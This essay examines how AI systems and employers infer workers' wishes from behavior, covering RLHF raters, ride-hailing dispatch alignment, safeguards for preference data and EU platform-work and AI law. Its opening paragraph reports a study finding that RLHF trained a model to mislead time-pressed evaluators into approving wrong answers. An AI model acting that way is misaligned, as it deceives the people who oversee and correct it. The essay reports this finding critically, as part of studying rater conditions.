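In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often. This shows that training can teach a model to persuade evaluators who are short of time. But the experiment did not compare different time limits, and its participants were not contractors worried about losing work.

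The reports on raters' conditions show that many raters feel rushed and insecure, but they don't compare ratings made under different conditions or trace a difference to a finished model. These conditions could have only a small effect on models, because developers also filter ratings and train on other data. A developer could measure the effect by randomly giving raters either 15 or 30 minutes to judge the same pairs of answers, some with planted errors. It could then train one model on each set of ratings and compare the models' mistakes. A similar experiment could test the scores.

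Employers need a way to catch careless raters. In Mas and Pallais's hiring experiment, more than a quarter of applicants seemed to be guessing. Mixing in questions with known answers is safer than rewarding agreement, because it doesn't penalize a rater who is right for disagreeing with her colleagues. This works for factual questions, but many comparisons, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, have no known answer.

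### What a dispatch program should aim for

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, disagree about how much a system should treat people's behavior as a guide to what they want. Ride-hailing is a hard case for all of them because a dispatch program has to serve both a platform that wants every trip covered and a driver who may not want a particular trip.

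AI developers could keep learning from behavior but use a better model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of "resource rationality", which assume that people decide as well as their limited time and attention allow. Such a model wouldn't treat every trip a driver accepts within a few seconds as a considered choice. But they warn that any list of known biases may omit important ones.

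Even a perfect model wouldn't determine whom the program should serve. If the model correctly estimated how much a driver feared refusing a trip, the program could use the estimate to stop sending her trips she dislikes, or to help the platform pay her less.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) doubts that behavior should be the target of alignment at all. He grants that revealed preferences are observable and can help a system respond quickly, but he raises several objections to acting on them. Besides the problem that many rewards fit the same behavior, he notes that behavior provides little information about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. For example, a driver's behavior on ordinary shifts doesn't show what she would want during a flood.

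His other objections would apply even if the program inferred every preference correctly. People sometimes want things that harm them, as when a driver takes a fourteenth hour of trips without realizing how tired she is. They also have preferences about other people, and some of these preferences are malicious. If passengers give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, a program that satisfies passengers' preferences will send those drivers less work. And some preferences are adaptive, meaning that people formed them by adjusting to limited options, so a program that gives people what they seem to want could entrench their disadvantage.

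Gabriel considers other targets, including what a person would want if she were rational and informed, and what is objectively in her interest. A program that served the driver's interest might stop offering her trips after 12 hours. She could object that her rent is due and that the platform has no right to decide this for her. Gabriel concludes that an AI system should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. This conclusion leaves open how the platform and its drivers would arrive at those principles.

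Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For a dispatch program, the norms might include telling drivers the destination before they accept, never lowering an offer because a driver seems desperate, and giving the platform an honest forecast of how many trips will go uncovered. These norms have a practical advantage over the other approaches because the program can follow them without knowing whether a driver likes airport trips. It would still need that information to choose between two trips that the norms allow.

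A platform that can deactivate drivers has much more bargaining power than they do, so the norms they negotiate could reflect the drivers' fear, just as their acceptance rates do.

Others look to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's views into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose deliberately whose feedback counts, what form it takes and how to combine it. Suppose 100 drivers rank three rules for assigning trips:

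| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 drivers | Nearest driver | Longest-waiting driver | Random driver |
| 40 drivers | Longest-waiting driver | Random driver | Nearest driver |

In a majority vote, sending the nearest driver wins by 60 to 40. But if the same drivers' preferences are combined by a Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, sending the longest-waiting driver wins by 140 points to 120. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that ordinary training on pooled comparisons in effect uses a Borda count if it ignores differences between people, so a developer who trains this way has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

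Social choice theory makes that decision explicit, but a fair voting rule can't correct distorted votes. If all 100 drivers fear that the platform will punish anyone who ranks the nearest-driver rule last, combining their rankings won't correct for that fear. The theory also doesn't specify how much weight to give the platform and its passengers.

Role-based norms seem the best starting point for a dispatch program, because they can limit what the platform does with an estimate of a driver's preferences, however accurate the estimate is. Drivers could help set those norms by secret ballot, and the program could use better models of choice only for decisions the norms leave open.

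### A procedure for learning what workers want

A company that wanted its system to learn drivers' preferences could start by recording the terms in force when drivers made each choice. For each accepted trip, it would store the bonus rules, any penalty for refusing and what the app showed the driver. This is easy because the company sets those terms. It also prevents errors like treating a ten-minute gap between an Amazon worker's scans as the same choice in years with different rules on idle time. But the official terms can differ from what drivers believe, so the company would also have to ask drivers what they expect to happen if they refuse a trip.

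Next, the company could vary the penalties. Suppose it has 1,000 drivers who each get 100 offers a week. Every week it picks 50 drivers at random and guarantees that their refusals won't affect their later offers, bonuses or accounts. If their acceptance rate falls from 95 to 70 percent, they turn down an extra 1,250 offers, or 1.25 percent of the company's total. Most of those trips could go to other drivers. The company should only relax penalties, since threatening randomly chosen people to study them would be hard to justify.

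The test would fail if drivers didn't believe the guarantee, and an employer with a record of broken promises might need an outside body to enforce it. The test also wouldn't show what would happen if all 1,000 drivers could refuse freely. The company might have to raise pay for the worst trips because fewer drivers would be willing to take them, and some drivers would then accept.

When a driver has few options, the system's estimate of what she wants should be less certain. Suppose she turned down $7 for a trip and accepted $9 for a similar one. If refusing costs her nothing, the least she would accept is between $7 and $9. If refusing might cost her up to $4, the least she would accept if she could refuse for free could be anywhere from $7 to $13. More offers at different prices could narrow the first range almost to a point, but the second would remain about $4 wide. An ordinary margin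 of error would leave out this remaining uncertainty, because it shrinks as data accumulate.

If a program acts only on confident estimates of what drivers prefer, it will tailor trips to drivers with good alternatives and neglect the rest, whose estimates have wider ranges. When the range is wide, the company should ask the driver what she prefers or use a default that drivers have agreed on. It also has to avoid prying into each driver's finances to find out how few options she has. Local unemployment, or the share of a city's drivers who work full time on the app, would be a cruder but less intrusive measure.

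The company could then check its estimates against drivers' confidential survey answers. An outside researcher would ask drivers to choose between hypothetical trips, with and without a penalty for refusing, and publish results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. If drivers say they would take 40 percent of late airport trips without a penalty, and they take about 40 percent when there is no penalty, the estimate is fairly reliable. If the answers and the behavior differ, the company knows something is wrong but not which to believe, since drivers may exaggerate their dislike of low-paying trips in the hope of better offers.

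Workers also need to trust whoever asks. Fortune (2025) describes a union complaint about a policy on "social spaces" that GlobalLogic introduced the same month an AI rater circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The rater, Ricardo Levario, said that workers who push for better conditions are "intimidated or fired". Workers who expect that treatment won't answer an employer's questionnaire candidly.

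The fifth safeguard is to keep preference data away from anyone who sets pay or discipline. A university or a body run jointly with drivers could hold the estimates and send the dispatch program only a list of suitable trips, never the lowest price each driver would accept. Platforms will find this safeguard the hardest to accept because they would lose the chance to tailor pay to each driver. Separation can also fail. Meta promised not to use its computer recordings in performance reviews, but later exposed private data from the program internally. A manager who notices that a driver no longer gets airport trips can also guess that the driver prefers to avoid them.

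Finally, drivers should be able to see and correct what the system has inferred. A driver might change "You like late airport trips" to "I take them when I think refusing will hurt me". Corrections work well for preferences that don't conflict with other drivers', such as a quiet route, but less well for scarce trips that everyone wants, because any driver can claim to prefer those. The company would need a separate rule for sharing out those trips, such as taking turns.

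The same procedure could apply to people who rate AI models. A developer could record the time limit and scoring rule with each rating, give some raters more time at random, and let them mark a comparison as impossible to judge in the time allowed. It could also collect a second, anonymous rating that doesn't affect anyone's score. Paying for the extra minutes would raise the cost of the data, but the developer could use them mainly for answers with many factual claims, where a short limit probably harms the ratings most.

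### Costs and the employer's interest in output

Employers have good reasons to measure work. A warehouse has to know how many parcels will leave tonight, and when the fundraising company relaxed its checks, many employees invented more pledges. Under the procedure, an employer can still record output, pay workers for it and investigate fraud. The procedure limits only what the employer may conclude about workers' wishes and who may use those conclusions. But a firm with 20 workers could hardly run a useful random test or keep a group's answers anonymous, and a platform with thin profits may not be able to cover the cost of many refused trips.

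A driver might object that she would rather the company knew nothing about her preferences, however carefully it handled them. That objection is strong wherever she can choose for herself. Letting her switch off airport trips without penalty takes less work than inferring whether she likes them, and it leaves less data to misuse. Inference is worthwhile mainly when there are too many decisions to ask about each one, as with hundreds of trip offers a week. Even then, a driver should be able to opt out and set a few simple rules instead.

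### What EU law allows employers to infer

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes furthest in limiting inferences about workers. It covers people who work through digital platforms, whether as employees or freelancers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives a figure of about 43 million such people in the EU. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. They also may not predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right such as joining a union, or infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, health or union membership.

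A worker's reservation wage, the least she will accept, is not on the list, so the directive doesn't specifically forbid a platform to estimate it from lawfully collected trip records. But the platform must disclose the main factors behind automated decisions, including those about pay, and explain how a worker's behavior affects them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also gain access to human review of significant decisions and the right to contest them. These rights would help a driver challenge a suspension, but they don't clearly let her correct an inference that late trips suit her.

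The ban on inferring psychological states could also complicate attempts to protect workers. A platform might break the ban by estimating how much each driver fears refusing trips. Estimating a penalty's effect on a large group of drivers would be safer, and would usually be enough to correct the records.

Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. All but four missed the deadline, and unions warned that some countries planned to weaken existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws and that about half of the other countries were debating bills. Lithuania appears to be the fourth. Until a country writes the directive into its law, workers there generally can't enforce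 it directly against a private company.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in any workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A call center that scored agents' moods from their tone of voice would probably break it, but one that judged them from the wording of a transcript probably wouldn't. The act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so a factory could still use a camera to spot signs of fatigue.

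The act also classes as high-risk many systems that assign tasks or evaluate workers, and imposes duties such as human oversight. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the rules won't cover tools outside the act's definition of AI. A scanner program that flags every ten-minute gap might be one of these. The EU's general data-protection law applies to such a program, as Amazon's fine in France showed, but a system can comply with that law and still set unreasonable targets.

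The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could fill some of these gaps. In December 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution with recommendations on algorithmic management in all workplaces. In July 2026, the Commission asked unions and employers for their views on five areas, including more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Pape noted that month, in *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), that it was not yet clear whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five.

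The consultation closed on September 28. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to ban intrusive surveillance, guarantee independent human review and require employers to suspend harmful systems, even when a vendor supplies the software. The proposal would still need approval from the Parliament and national governments. Until such a law takes effect, the directive's specific bans will protect a courier in Italy from some inferences by her platform but won't apply to a picker in an Italian warehouse.
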